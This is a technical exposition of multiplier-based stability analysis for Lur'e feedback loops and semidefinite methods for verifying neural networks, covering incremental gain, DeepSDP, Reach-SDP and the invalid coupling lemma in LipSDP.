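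The filters work because of an inequality between a signal and its delayed copy. Let φ be nondecreasing with φ(0) = 0, and let F be its integral, F(x) = ∫₀ˣ φ(s) ds. F is convex, so its graph lies above its tangents, and for any two numbers a and b

(a − b)φ(a) ≥ F(a) − F(b).

Turner puts a = x(t) and b = x(t − τ) and integrates over all t. The right side vanishes because F(x(t)) and F(x(t − τ)) have the same integral. What remains is

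∫ x(t)φ(x(t)) dt ≥ ∫ x(t − τ)φ(x(t)) dt for every τ.

In words, the output of φ correlates with its own input at least as strongly as with a shifted copy of that input. Multiplying this inequality by h(τ) and integrating over τ shows that ∫ (Mx)(t)φ(x(t)) dt ≥ 0. If the slope of φ is restricted to [0, β], the integral is also nonnegative with x − φ(x)/β in place of x in Mx.

A loop then has finite gain if some filter M makes the real part of M(jω)(G(jω) + 1/β) at least ε > 0 at every frequency. Setting M = 1 gives the circle criterion, so the new test covers every slope-restricted loop that the circle criterion covers. The circle criterion requires the phase (angle in the complex plane) of G(jω) + 1/β to stay within 90 degrees of zero. When the phase goes further, multiplying by M(jω) can rotate the number back toward the positive real axis. If φ is odd, meaning φ(−x) = −φ(x), the weights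 h(τ) may also be negative, which allows more filters, as long as ∫ |h(τ)| dτ < 1. Finding a suitable M is harder than checking the circle criterion, but Turner reports that results in continuous and discrete time suggest that the existence of such an M is fairly close to necessary for stability.

These multipliers fail the subtraction test. Two discrete-time signals that are zero outside steps 1 and 2 are enough to show this when φ is ReLU.

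| Step | First signal x₁ | Second signal x₂ | Δx | Δφ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each signal satisfies the inequality by itself, but the differences do not. The sum of Δx(t)Δφ(t) is 0 + 1 = 1. With Δx delayed by one step, the only nonzero product is Δx(1)Δφ(2) = 2, so the inequality would require 1 ≥ 2. The version for slope restrictions fails on the same numbers. Δ(x − φ) is 2 in step 1 and 0 in step 2, so a filter that subtracts h times the previous value gives the sum −2h, which is negative for any h > 0.

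The derivation fails because it uses the same function F at times t and t − τ, but the relation between Δx and Δφ depends on where the two signals are. In step 1 both are on the flat part of ReLU, where a difference in the input has no effect, and in step 2 both are on the part with slope 1. The relation between Δx and Δφ therefore changes with time, even though φ is fixed.

According to Heath and colleagues, Kulkarni and Safonov showed in 2002 that dynamic multipliers do not in general preserve the incremental inequality. Kulkarni and Safonov also found it somewhat ironic that the definition of stability Zames used with Falb no longer required continuity. Miller (2025), in *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems*, still warns that adding these multipliers to an incremental analysis may produce invalid certificates. In network verification, coupling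 multipliers compare two neurons instead of two points in time, and the same error occurred in Lipschitz certificates.

### Two oscillations from one input

A proof that fails the subtraction test leaves open whether the loop is incrementally stable, since another proof might succeed. Fromion and Safonov settled the matter in 2004 with a loop that has a valid multiplier and an infinite incremental gain. Its linear part is

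G(s) = c/((s² + 0.1s + 1)(s + 100)) with c = 909,

and φ has the slope restriction [0, 1]. (Heath and colleagues print the first factor as s² + 0.1 + s, an apparent misprint, since only s² + 0.1s + 1 reproduces the limits they calculate from it.) The multiplier (1 + 9s)/(1 + 10⁻⁶s) proves that the gain is finite.

Under the input sin 2t, the loop has two attracting periodic responses, and as with the Duffing oscillator, the initial state determines which one it follows. Fromion and Safonov used a smooth φ. Heath and colleagues found the same behaviour in simulations with ordinary saturation, which leaves values between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces values outside that range with the nearer limit. In one response, the signal never reaches the limits, so the loop behaves linearly. In the other, the signal saturates in every cycle.

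A rough calculation shows why both responses can persist. At the frequency of the input, G is close to −3. In the small response, φ has slope 1, so the factor 1 + G is about −2 and the input of φ has an amplitude of about 0.5, well inside the limits. A large oscillation spends much of its time in saturation, which lowers the average slope of φ. When that average is near 1/3, the factor 1 + G/3 is close to zero, so the loop amplifies the input strongly enough to stay in saturation.

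This loop satisfies the circle criterion when c is below 20.77. In that range, it is incrementally stable and has one periodic response. The multiplier proves finite gain even when c is more than forty times that value, but no version of its proof can rule out the second oscillation.

### Does a loop need finite incremental gain?

If noise is the concern, Heath and colleagues argue that finite gain often suffices. Persistent noise has infinite energy, so they measure its power instead:

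‖u‖_P = limsup (1/T ∫₀ᵀ u(t)² dt)^½ as T → ∞.

Here ‖u‖_P is the root-mean-square value of u over a long time. Suppose a loop has gain h. Cutting off its input at time T does not change the output before T, because the loop cannot respond to future input. The energy of the output up to T is therefore at most h² times the energy of the input up to T. Dividing by T, letting T grow and taking square roots gives ‖H(u)‖_P ≤ h‖u‖_P. Noise of small power therefore produces an output of small power, whether or not the loop is continuous. This still holds if the input also contains a signal of finite energy, since such a signal has zero power.

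This argument measures signals from zero, which limits its use when the loop also has a steady input. The loop with two resting points has gain 10, so noise of power 0.01 by itself gives an output of power at most 0.1. But if the loop rests at 0.5 under a constant input of 0.5, adding a single pulse of 0.56, which has zero power, moves it permanently to 5. This jump is consistent with a gain of 10 because both resting points are at most ten times the steady input.

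In *Multiplier analysis of Lurye systems with power signals*, Heath and Carrasco (2024) introduced finite-gain offset stability to cover steady inputs. It requires every constant input to have its own steady output, and a single gain to bound deviations from that output. They proved that a loop has this property if there is a suitable O'Shea-Zames-Falb multiplier that does not rely on φ being odd.

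The proof subtracts a constant trajectory instead of an arbitrary one. Let v̄ be the steady input of φ. Deviations from the steady state pass through the function

φ(x + v̄) − φ(v̄),

which is the graph of φ with the origin moved to (v̄, φ(v̄)). This function does not change with time. It also has the same slope restriction as φ, so the area argument goes through and the same multiplier works for every v̄. The loop with two resting points does not contradict the theorem, since its function g violates the slope restriction.

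A function that is odd about the origin is usually not odd about another point. For example, saturation with limits of ±1 has limits of 0.61 and −1.39 when measured from v̄ = 0.39. A multiplier with negative weights may therefore be valid for the unforced loop but not after a constant input shifts the steady state.

Heath and Carrasco demonstrate the difference with a loop in discrete time,

G(z) = c(2z + 0.92)/(z(z − 0.5)),

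where φ is saturation. They apply a step input of 2.7, then apply the same step one sample later. The two inputs differ in a single sample. For c = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the difference between the outputs dies out. For c = 1, the loop settles into an oscillation that repeats every three steps. The second output is a late copy of the first, so the two differ forever. The loop does have a stable resting point under this input, with v̄ ≈ 0.39, but a step from rest does not lead there.

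Heath and colleagues use multipliers to bound the gain from r to the output of φ in this loop. The table gives their bounds for five values of c. The bound in the second column also limits the incremental gain, by the subtraction argument.

| c | Circle criterion: incremental gain | Multipliers without oddness: gain about every steady state | Multipliers with oddness: gain about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
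| 0.6 | 12.76 | 3.76 | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | none | 5.73 | 4.69 |
| 0.8 | none | 10.96 | 7.07 |
| 0.9 | none | 121.28 | 12.42 |
| 1.0 | none | none | 31.74 |

Every loop in the table has a finite gain. At c = 0.6, where the circle criterion already holds, dynamic multipliers reduce the bound on the gain from 12.76 to 3.39. This does not prove that the incremental gain is at most 3.39, because the multiplier used to get that bound fails the subtraction test.

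Zames's concern about noise is thus justified for some loops and inputs. A loop that has to hold a set point despite noise does not need finite incremental gain if a multiplier without oddness exists, and requiring the circle criterion would reject the loops with c from 0.7 to 0.9 for no benefit. But the guarantee concerns average power about a constant, so it allows rare large excursions and does not cover noise added to an input that keeps varying.

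### Periodic inputs and Altshuller's multipliers

Even without noise, a periodic input can produce subharmonics, which are responses with a longer period than the input. Heath and colleagues simulated the loop of Fromion and Safonov with a deadzone, a function that is zero for |x| < 0.5 and has slope 1 outside that interval. The input sin 2t has period π. One response also has period π, but two others have period 3π.

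The discrete-time loop with c = 0.9 has a unique steady state for every constant input, as the table shows. With a deadzone and an input that repeats every five steps, the loop did not settle into any cycle. Its response had a strong component with period 40 and small variations that persisted over a million steps. The estimated Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearby trajectories separate, was 0.012, and a positive value indicates chaos. Heath and colleagues believe this is the first example of chaos in a loop whose finite gain is guaranteed. The evidence is numerical, so they describe the behaviour as apparently chaotic.

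Altshuller found multipliers that exclude such responses for an input of known period T. They use only delays that are whole multiples of T:

(Mv)(t) = v(t) − Σₙ hₙ v(t − nT), with h₀ = 0, hₙ ≥ 0 and Σₙ hₙ < 1.

Let v*(t) be the input of φ in a response of period T. A deviation x from v*(t) passes through the function φ(x + v*(t)) − φ(v*(t)), which varies with time and repeats every T. Comparing a signal with its copy delayed by nT therefore uses the same function at both times, so the inequality between them holds again. Heath and colleagues also prove that, conversely, for any O'Shea-Zames-Falb multiplier outside Altshuller's class, the inequality is violated by some function that is nondecreasing in its input and has period T in time.

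If a suitable multiplier of this kind exists, a response with period T is unique and attracts every trajectory. The theorem assumes that such a response exists. Altshuller called its existence well known, but Heath and colleagues found no evidence for that claim. They prove that a response with period T exists when the loop has a slope restriction, its linear part is finite-dimensional or has delays, and its input is Lipschitz in time.

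These multipliers fill part of the gap between the circle criterion and finite gain. In the loop of Fromion and Safonov, the circle criterion works only up to c = 20.77. At c = 50, Altshuller's multipliers still prove a unique response for periods from π to 1.08π. For period π, no such multiplier exists once c exceeds 73.37, far below c = 909, where the two oscillations appear.

They cannot prove uniqueness for all periods unless the circle criterion already does. At a frequency ω, take the period T = π/ω. A delay by nT then multiplies a sine wave of that frequency by (−1)ⁿ, so

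M(jω) = 1 − Σₙ hₙ(−1)ⁿ.

This is a positive real number because the weights add up to less than 1. M therefore cannot change the phase of G(jω) + 1/β, so the real part of G(jω) + 1/β must be positive by itself. If this must hold for every period, it must hold at every frequency, which is the circle criterion's condition.

### Positive systems

For some linear systems, a test much simpler than a multiplier search gives incremental results. In 1957 Kalman conjectured that a Lur'e system is stable if replacing φ with any line y = γx, with slope γ in the allowed interval, gives a stable system. An older conjecture by Aizerman has the same form but uses a sector bound. Both are false in general. *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems*, by Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2025), cites counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture with four state variables in continuous time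 and two in discrete time.

The same paper proves Kalman's conjecture for linear systems that are externally positive. From a zero initial state, such a system responds to a nonnegative input with a nonnegative output. Here the feedback enters with a plus sign. Let p(t) ≥ 0 be the response of the output to a brief unit pulse at the input from φ, let q(t) ≥ 0 be the response to a pulse at the external input r, and let φ satisfy |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ δ|a − b| for all a and b. Subtracting two trajectories that start from the same state and taking absolute values gives

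|Δy(t)| ≤ δ ∫₀ᵗ p(t − s)|Δy(s)| ds + ∫₀ᵗ q(t − s)|Δr(s)| ds.

Convolution with p increases the size of a signal by a factor of at most ∫ p(t) dt, which equals G(0), the steady-state gain from φ to y. With Gₑ(0) = ∫ q(t) dt for the external input, this leads to

‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ Gₑ(0)/(1 − δG(0)) · ‖r₁ − r₂‖.

The missing condition, δG(0) < 1, follows from the stability of the linear loops. This condition would not be enough for a general linear system, because a pulse response that changes sign can have a small integral even when the integral of its absolute value is large. The proof passes the subtraction test because every step compares the two trajectories at the same instant. The loop x(k + 1) = φ(x(k)) + d(k) is a discrete-time example. Its linear part is a one-step delay with G(0) = 1, so δ = 0.9 again gives an incremental gain of 10.

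The result also covers biases and systems with several inputs and outputs. Positive systems still need an incremental condition on φ. Earlier work proved versions of Aizerman's conjecture for positive systems, but the results that assumed only a sector bound concerned the stability of the origin. Piengeon and Guiver, in *A linear dissipativity approach to incremental input-to-state stability*, obtain an incremental version by imposing an incremental gain condition on the nonlinear term.

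Miller computes incremental gains of positive loops in discrete time by linear programming. One example is a population model with five state variables and a nonlinearity with slopes between 0 and 0.05. Its output rests at 0.8175 without external input. The incremental gain, measured by the largest difference at any time, is at most about 5.07, so inputs of size up to 0.1 can eventually move the output by at most 0.507. When Miller raises the slope limit to 0.125, the linear program has no solution, so it gives no bound.

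None of these results applies to the loop of Fromion and Safonov. Its linear part is lightly damped, so its response to a pulse keeps changing sign.

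## Reachable sets from constraints at a single input

The S-procedure can also be used to bound the outputs of a network without feedback over a given set of inputs. The proof has to cover every input in the set but doesn't require comparing two of them, so constraints at a single input are enough. Fazlyab and colleagues turned this idea into a semidefinite program called DeepSDP.

### Combining inputs, activations and unsafe outputs

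Let v be the vector that contains the network's input x, the outputs of all its neurons and the number 1. DeepSDP uses three quadratic forms in v.

The quadratic form for the input set is nonnegative at every allowed input. For example, if an entry xᵢ of the input must lie between l and u, then (xᵢ − l)(u − xᵢ) ≥ 0. Adding such constraints with nonnegative weights gives a constraint of the form vᵀM_in v ≥ 0.

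The form for the activation functions, vᵀM_mid v, is a weighted sum of sector bounds and other constraints on the neurons. It is nonnegative at every input.

The quadratic form vᵀM_out v is positive exactly when the output is unsafe. If safety means cᵀf(x) ≤ d, this form equals 2(cᵀf(x) − d).

The solver looks for weights that make M_in + M_mid + M_out negative semidefinite. If it finds them, no allowed input leads to an unsafe output. At such an input, the first two quadratic forms would be nonnegative and the third positive, so their sum would be positive, but a negative semidefinite matrix never gives a positive value.

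The limit d and the weights both appear linearly in this linear matrix inequality, so the solver can minimize d to find the best bound this method can prove in the direction c. Repeating this for several directions gives a polytope that contains the outputs.

Take a single neuron y = φ(x + 1) with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, where φ has the sector bound [0, 1]. The constraints are 1 − x² ≥ 0 and y(x + 1 − y) ≥ 0. With a weight of ½ on each, they prove y ≤ 2:

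2 − y = ½(1 − x²) + ½y(x + 1 − y) + ½(x − y/2)² + ⅜(y − 2)².

Every term on the right is nonnegative. ReLU reaches y = 2 at x = 1, so the bound cannot be improved. The bound also holds for the zigzag functions in the sector, even though their slopes are unbounded.

### Why the vector contains a 1

A quadratic form in x and y alone keeps its sign when both are multiplied by the same number. If a constraint on that sign allows a point (x, y), it also allows (10x, 10y), so such constraints cannot confine y to a bounded interval. The 1 in the vector lets the form include constants and linear terms, because each can be written as a product of two entries, such as y = y · 1.

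DeepSDP needs such terms in several places. The boundaries l and u of the input set and the limit d on the output are constants. The biases are constants too, and in the example the bias contributes the term y · 1 to the sector bound. The offset sector of the sigmoid σ about 0 contains the constant ½:

(σ(z) − ½)(z/4 − σ(z) + ½) ≥ 0.

The constant 1 also allows constraints based on bounds on an activation function's values. For tanh, these bounds give (1 + tanh z)(1 − tanh z) ≥ 0. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the linear inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, together with the equation y(y − z) = 0, describe the function exactly.

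The linear matrix inequality of Hashemi and colleagues for pairs of inputs has the same structure, but its vector contains differences and has no constant entry 1, because biases and other constants cancel in the subtraction.

The bounds for a ReLU network can be loose even though the constraints are exact. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains the usual semidefinite relaxation. The products of every two entries of v form the matrix vvᵀ, which is positive semidefinite and has rank 1. The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation drops it, which admits matrices that do not come from any input. According to *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025), DeepSDP is the dual of such a relaxation. The paper gives conditions under which the relaxation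 is exact for a network with a single neuron or a single layer of neurons. For a single layer with a box of inputs, it reduces the question to the one-neuron case if the weight matrix is diagonal, so that each neuron depends on only one entry of the input.

### Bounds on random networks

Fazlyab and colleagues tested DeepSDP on random ReLU networks with ten inputs, one output and up to five hidden layers. Each entry of the input could differ from 1 by up to 0.2. They compared DeepSDP's upper bounds on the output with the exact maximum, found by a mixed-integer program, and with the bounds from two other methods: an earlier semidefinite relaxation by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and a linear relaxation by Wong and Kolter. The table gives averages over 100 networks for each depth.

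| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | Earlier semidefinite relaxation | Linear relaxation | DeepSDP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 | 8.26 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 | 34.18 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 | 78.95 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 | 164.63 |

With two hidden layers, DeepSDP's bound is about 24% above the exact maximum, while the linear relaxation's bound is almost four times the maximum but takes negligible time to compute. The exact method took 0.04 seconds for one layer and 26 seconds for two. The comparison has no exact values for deeper networks, so it is unclear how much of the growth in DeepSDP's bound, from 2.52 to 218.8, comes from larger outputs and how much from looseness.

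### Two neurons on one graph

DeepSDP can also use coupling multipliers, which apply the slope restriction to two neurons at the same input instead of one neuron at two inputs. If neurons i and j receive the values zᵢ and zⱼ, the constraint is

(φ(zᵢ) − φ(zⱼ) − α(zᵢ − zⱼ))(β(zᵢ − zⱼ) − φ(zᵢ) + φ(zⱼ)) ≥ 0.

It holds at every input, so the solver can add it to M_mid with any weight λᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The two neurons can be in different layers if all layers use the same φ. Fazlyab and colleagues compare the layers to the time steps of a dynamical system that applies the same nonlinearity at every step. In this comparison, coupling neurons across layers is the counterpart of an O'Shea-Zames-Falb multiplier.

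### A network that needs the coupling

The network

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) + tanh(1 − x) − 0.5

has two neurons. Since tanh is odd, tanh(x + 1) = −tanh(−x − 1). With the pre-activations z₁ = −x − 1 and z₂ = −x + 1, the network becomes

f(x) = tanh z₂ − tanh z₁ − 0.5.

The difference z₂ − z₁ is 2 at every input. Let s = tanh z₂ − tanh z₁. The slope restriction [0, 1] gives the coupling constraint s(2 − s) ≥ 0, and the S-procedure turns it into two bounds:

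2 − s = ½s(2 − s) + ½(2 − s)² ≥ 0,
s = ½s(2 − s) + ½s² ≥ 0.

So s lies between 0 and 2, and f(x) lies in [−0.5, 1.5] for every real x.

The true range is (−0.5, 1.023]. The maximum is 2 tanh 1 − 0.5 at x = 0, and f approaches −0.5 without reaching it as x goes to plus or minus infinity. The lower bound from the coupling is therefore the best possible. The upper bound is too high for tanh, but the slope restriction alone cannot give a lower one, because the function φ(z) = z also has slopes in [0, 1] and would make f equal to 1.5 everywhere.

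The sector bounds of the two neurons give no finite bound over all x. To see this, replace tanh in the rewritten network with the zigzag function φ(z) = z(1 + sin(πz/2))/2, which has the sector bound [0, 1]. The output becomes

φ(z₂) − φ(z₁) − 0.5 = 0.5 − x cos(πx/2),

which grows without limit at x = 2, 6, 10 and so on. At x = 2, the difference φ(z₂) − φ(z₁) is 3, so the coupling constraint is false for this function. Even if the input is limited to |x| ≤ 10, the sector bounds allow every output from −9.5 to 10.5.

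| Constraints on the neurons | What they prove about f(x) for all real x |
|---|---|
| sector bound [0, 1] on each neuron | no finite bound |
| values of each neuron between −1 and 1 | −2.5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1.5 |
| coupling with slope restriction [0, 1] | −0.5 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1.5 |

Using the coupling and the limits on the values together does not lower the upper bound, because saturation at ±1 satisfies both constraints and makes f equal to 1.5 at x = 0.

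The way the network is written also matters. With the original pre-activations x + 1 and 1 − x, the output contains the sum of the two activations, but the coupling restricts their difference. For an odd function, the point (−z, −φ(z)) is on the graph whenever (z, φ(z)) is. Comparing this reflected point of one neuron with the point of the other restricts the sum as well:

0 ≤ φ(x + 1) + φ(1 − x) ≤ 2.

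This constraint gives the same interval without rewriting the network. The interval does not bound the Lipschitz constant of f.

In experiments by Fazlyab and colleagues, coupling neurons in different layers tightened the bounds, especially for deep networks, but coupling neurons within one layer made no difference. The two-neuron network is different because its input is unrestricted. In the experiments, the inputs came from small boxes, and the researchers computed an interval for every neuron in advance, which already removes much of the freedom that a sector bound leaves.

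Coupling every pair of neurons takes a lot of computation because a network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, each with its own weight. Most of the couplings turned out to be redundant, but Fazlyab and colleagues had no method for predicting which ones would help.

### Splitting the matrix

Without coupling, most entries of DeepSDP's matrix are zero, because an activation constraint links a neuron only to the layer before it. The safety condition can also link the input to the last hidden layer, and the constant 1 appears with every variable.

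*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) uses this structure to break the large matrix inequality into smaller ones. It treats the rows of the matrix as the vertices of a graph, with an edge wherever an entry may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. When the graph is chordal, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal group of mutually connected vertices. Xue and colleagues prove that the graph for DeepSDP without coupling is chordal, so splitting the matrix loses no accuracy. The time to solve a semidefinite program typically grows at least with the cube of the matrix size, so a problem with several small matrices can be much faster to solve than one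 with a single large matrix. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* uses the same kind of splitting for its own semidefinite programs, with a solver that can merge overlapping groups.

Xue and colleagues leave out coupling partly because of a footnote stating that only diagonal weight matrices are valid for "sector-bounded" functions. A diagonal matrix gives each neuron its own constraint without coupling them. The footnote is correct for functions with only a sector bound, as the zigzag function shows. But Xue and colleagues define "sector-bounded" by the slopes of chords, and coupling at a single input is valid for functions that meet that definition. Their certificates remain sound, since leaving out a true constraint can only loosen a bound. Coupling every pair of neurons would also fill in the zeros that make the splitting possible, although Xue and colleagues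 show that extra constraints between adjacent layers leave the pattern of zeros intact.

### Reachable sets of a feedback loop

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, extend the method to a linear system controlled by a ReLU network,

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c(t).

The control u(t) is the network's output, clipped to the actuator's limits. The clipping can be written as two more ReLU layers, so the same constraints describe it. The next state is then linear in the current state, the last layer and the constant 1, and one semidefinite program bounds it in a chosen direction. The set computed for one step becomes the input set for the next, so any looseness carries over to later steps.

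In one example, the state consists of a position and a velocity. The network has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons and imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses each control by solving an optimization problem. Hu and colleagues prove that from every state with a position between 2.5 and 3 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25, the system stays within the state limits and in six steps brings both values between −0.25 and 0.25. Each reachable set is a polytope with eight sides, so the proof takes 48 semidefinite programs. They also verify a quadrotor with six state variables and a network with two layers of 32 neurons, over ten steps of 0.1 seconds.

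These proofs cover a fixed number of steps. To cover all later times, Fazlyab and colleagues look for an invariant set, a set that the loop maps into itself. For an unstable system with two state variables limited to ±5, the largest invariant box they found has both variables between −0.65 and 0.65.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces Reach-SDP's semidefinite program with a linear program to handle larger problems. It also allows for uncertainty in the system and tightens the result by splitting the input set.

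### Coupling the time steps of a ReLU loop

In a feedback loop, a single neuron produces a new point on the graph of φ at every time step. Vahedi Noori and colleagues couple these points along one trajectory. If the neuron has inputs v(k) and outputs w(k), stacked into vectors v and w, their constraint for functions with φ(0) = 0 and slopes in [0, 1] is

wᵀQ₀(v − w) ≥ 0.

The matrix Q₀ must have nonpositive entries off the diagonal and nonnegative row and column sums. (Their written definition requires nonnegative entries off the diagonal, which is a slip. With zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, the ReLU inputs 1 and −1 would give −1. Their later lemma has the correct sign.)

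ReLU satisfies many more constraints of this type. Both w(k) and w(k) − v(k) are nonnegative at every step, so the product of any two of these numbers is nonnegative, even if they come from different steps.

They test the constraints on a loop with the same linear part as the discrete-time loop of Heath and Carrasco, again scaled by c. With comparisons across up to four steps, they prove stability up to c = 0.9109 with the slope restriction and up to about c = 221 with the ReLU constraints. The slope restriction alone cannot prove stability beyond c ≈ 1.09, because it allows φ(v) = v, which makes the loop unstable beyond that value.

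For ReLU, a direct calculation shows that even 221 is not the limit. The loop satisfies

v(k + 1) = 0.5v(k) − 2c w(k) − 0.92c w(k − 1).

If c ≥ 1/4, a positive v(k) makes v(k + 1) zero or negative, because 0.5 − 2c is at most zero. From then on, no term on the right-hand side is positive, so v stays at or below zero and w is zero. After one more step, v halves each time. So the loop is stable for every c ≥ 1/4, and the slope restriction already establishes stability for the smaller values.

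## Lipschitz bounds and the coupling error of 2019

A Lipschitz bound concerns pairs of inputs, so its proof needs constraints that hold for the differences between them. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. The simplest upper bound is the product of the norms of the weight matrices, where the norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This bound holds if φ never changes by more than its input does. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues published a semidefinite program called LipSDP that gives tighter bounds. Its most general version wrongly applies coupling multipliers, which are valid at a single input, to the differences between two inputs.

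### From two evaluations to a matrix inequality

A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁. Evaluate it at two inputs and subtract. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs, Δz the difference between the vectors that enter the hidden layer, and Δφ the difference between the vectors that leave it. The biases cancel:

Δz = W₀Δx,  Δf = W₁Δφ.

Each neuron satisfies the slope restriction

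(Δφᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δφᵢ) ≥ 0.

Multiply this by 2λᵢ with λᵢ ≥ 0, add up the neurons and collect the weights λᵢ in a diagonal matrix T. The sum is

−2αβ ΔzᵀTΔz + 2(α + β) ΔzᵀTΔφ − 2 ΔφᵀTΔφ ≥ 0.

The goal is to prove ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². By the S-procedure, it is enough to find weights for which the left side of the sum, plus ‖W₁Δφ‖² − ρ‖Δx‖², is never positive, whatever the vectors Δx and Δφ are. Substituting W₀Δx for Δz turns this into the condition that the matrix with block rows

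(−2αβW₀ᵀTW₀ − ρI, (α + β)W₀ᵀT) and ((α + β)TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁)

is negative semidefinite. The unknowns ρ and T appear linearly, so a solver can minimize ρ, and √ρ is then a Lipschitz bound for f. For deeper networks, LipSDP stacks the neurons of all layers into one vector and gives each of them its own weight.

If φ has the slope restriction [0, 1], the result is never worse than the product of the norms. To see this, choose T = ‖W₁‖²I. Since ‖W₁Δφ‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖²‖Δφ‖², the terms other than −ρ‖Δx‖² add up to at most

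‖W₁‖²(2ΔzᵀΔφ − ‖Δφ‖²) ≤ ‖W₁‖²‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖W₁‖²‖W₀‖²‖Δx‖²,

so ρ = (‖W₀‖‖W₁‖)² satisfies the matrix inequality.

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) also argues that a solution always exists, but it uses half this T, and the argument can fail with that choice. For a single neuron with both weights equal to 1, half of T is ½, and the matrix with rows (−ρ, ½) and (½, 0) is not negative semidefinite for any ρ. Doubling T repairs the argument, so the paper's conclusion is still correct.

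### Lemma 1 and the difference of differences

Fazlyab and colleagues did not limit T to diagonal matrices. Their Lemma 1 allows every matrix in the set 𝒯ₙ, which consists of the sums

T = Σᵢ λᵢᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ λᵢⱼ (eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ with all λᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

where eᵢ is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The first sum is diagonal. The second contains the coupling multipliers.

Let x and y now be two vectors of inputs to the neurons. For the slope restriction [0, 1], the coupling term for neurons i and j amounts to the claim that

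(Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)((Δxᵢ − Δxⱼ) − (Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Δxᵢ − Δxⱼ equals (xᵢ − xⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ), so it involves four points on the graph of φ. A slope restriction limits the slope of the chord between any two of these points, but it doesn't relate the change along one chord to the change along another.

The published proof goes wrong when it shifts the origin. For each neuron it defines

φ̃ᵢ(δ) = φ(xᵢ + δ) − φ(xᵢ),

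which has the same slope restriction as φ and is zero at δ = 0. It then applies a second lemma, which allows coupling between neurons that share one activation function. But φ̃ᵢ and φ̃ⱼ are generally different functions when xᵢ ≠ xⱼ, because they start from different places on the graph. The diagonal terms survive because each of them involves only one neuron. Dynamic multipliers in feedback theory fail for the same reason, with two times in place of two neurons.

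Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved the lemma with a ReLU example. They take x = (0, 1), y = (−1.5, 0) and T = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ. Then Δx = (1.5, 1) and Δφ = (0, 1), so the quadratic form in the lemma is

2(Δx₁ − Δx₂)(Δφ₁ − Δφ₂) − 2(Δφ₁ − Δφ₂)² = 2(0.5)(−1) − 2 = −3.

The paper prints −2, which is the value for y = (−1, 0). Either number is negative and refutes the lemma.

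The same idea shows that no coupling weight is small enough to be safe. Suppose neuron i moves along the flat part of ReLU, neuron j moves along the part with slope 1, and the other neurons don't move. Then Δφᵢ = 0 and Δφⱼ = Δxⱼ, and for any symmetric T the form reduces to

2TᵢⱼΔxᵢΔxⱼ.

The two steps can have equal or opposite signs, so this is negative for some pair of inputs unless Tᵢⱼ = 0. For ReLU, T must therefore be diagonal.

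Changing the activation function does not help either. Let both neurons take the same step δ, one from u and the other from v. Then Δxᵢ − Δxⱼ = 0, and the claimed inequality becomes −(Δφᵢ − Δφⱼ)² ≥ 0. It can hold only if

φ(u + δ) − φ(u) = φ(v + δ) − φ(v) for all u, v and δ.

The only continuous functions with this property are straight lines, so the coupled lemma is false for every nonlinear activation function.

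### Bounds for the two-neuron network

Pauli and colleagues also show the effect on a complete network, the two-neuron tanh network f(x) = tanh z₂ − tanh z₁ − 0.5, with z₁ = −x − 1 and z₂ = −x + 1. Coupling at a single input gave a correct bound on this network's output. For x between −π/2 and π/2, the network stays within 0.0843 of a cosine.

Its derivative is

f′(x) = tanh²(1 − x) − tanh²(1 + x),

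which is steepest near x = ±1.06, where its size is 0.933. This is the Lipschitz constant. Pauli and colleagues estimate it as about 1 from the slope of the cosine, which is close enough for their purpose.

The weights are W₀ = (−1, −1)ᵀ and W₁ = (−1, 1). Both have norm √2, so the product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2.

For the diagonal version of LipSDP, let u = −Δx. Both neurons see this same change, because z₁ and z₂ differ by a constant. Let a and b be the changes in tanh z₁ and tanh z₂, so that Δf = b − a. With T equal to the identity matrix, the proof is

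u² − (b − a)² = 2a(u − a) + 2b(u − b) + (u − a − b)² ≥ 0.

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the slope restriction, so |Δf| ≤ |Δx| and the bound is 1. The slope restriction [0, 1] cannot give a smaller bound, because ReLU also satisfies it, and with ReLU this network has a slope of −1 between x = −1 and x = 1.

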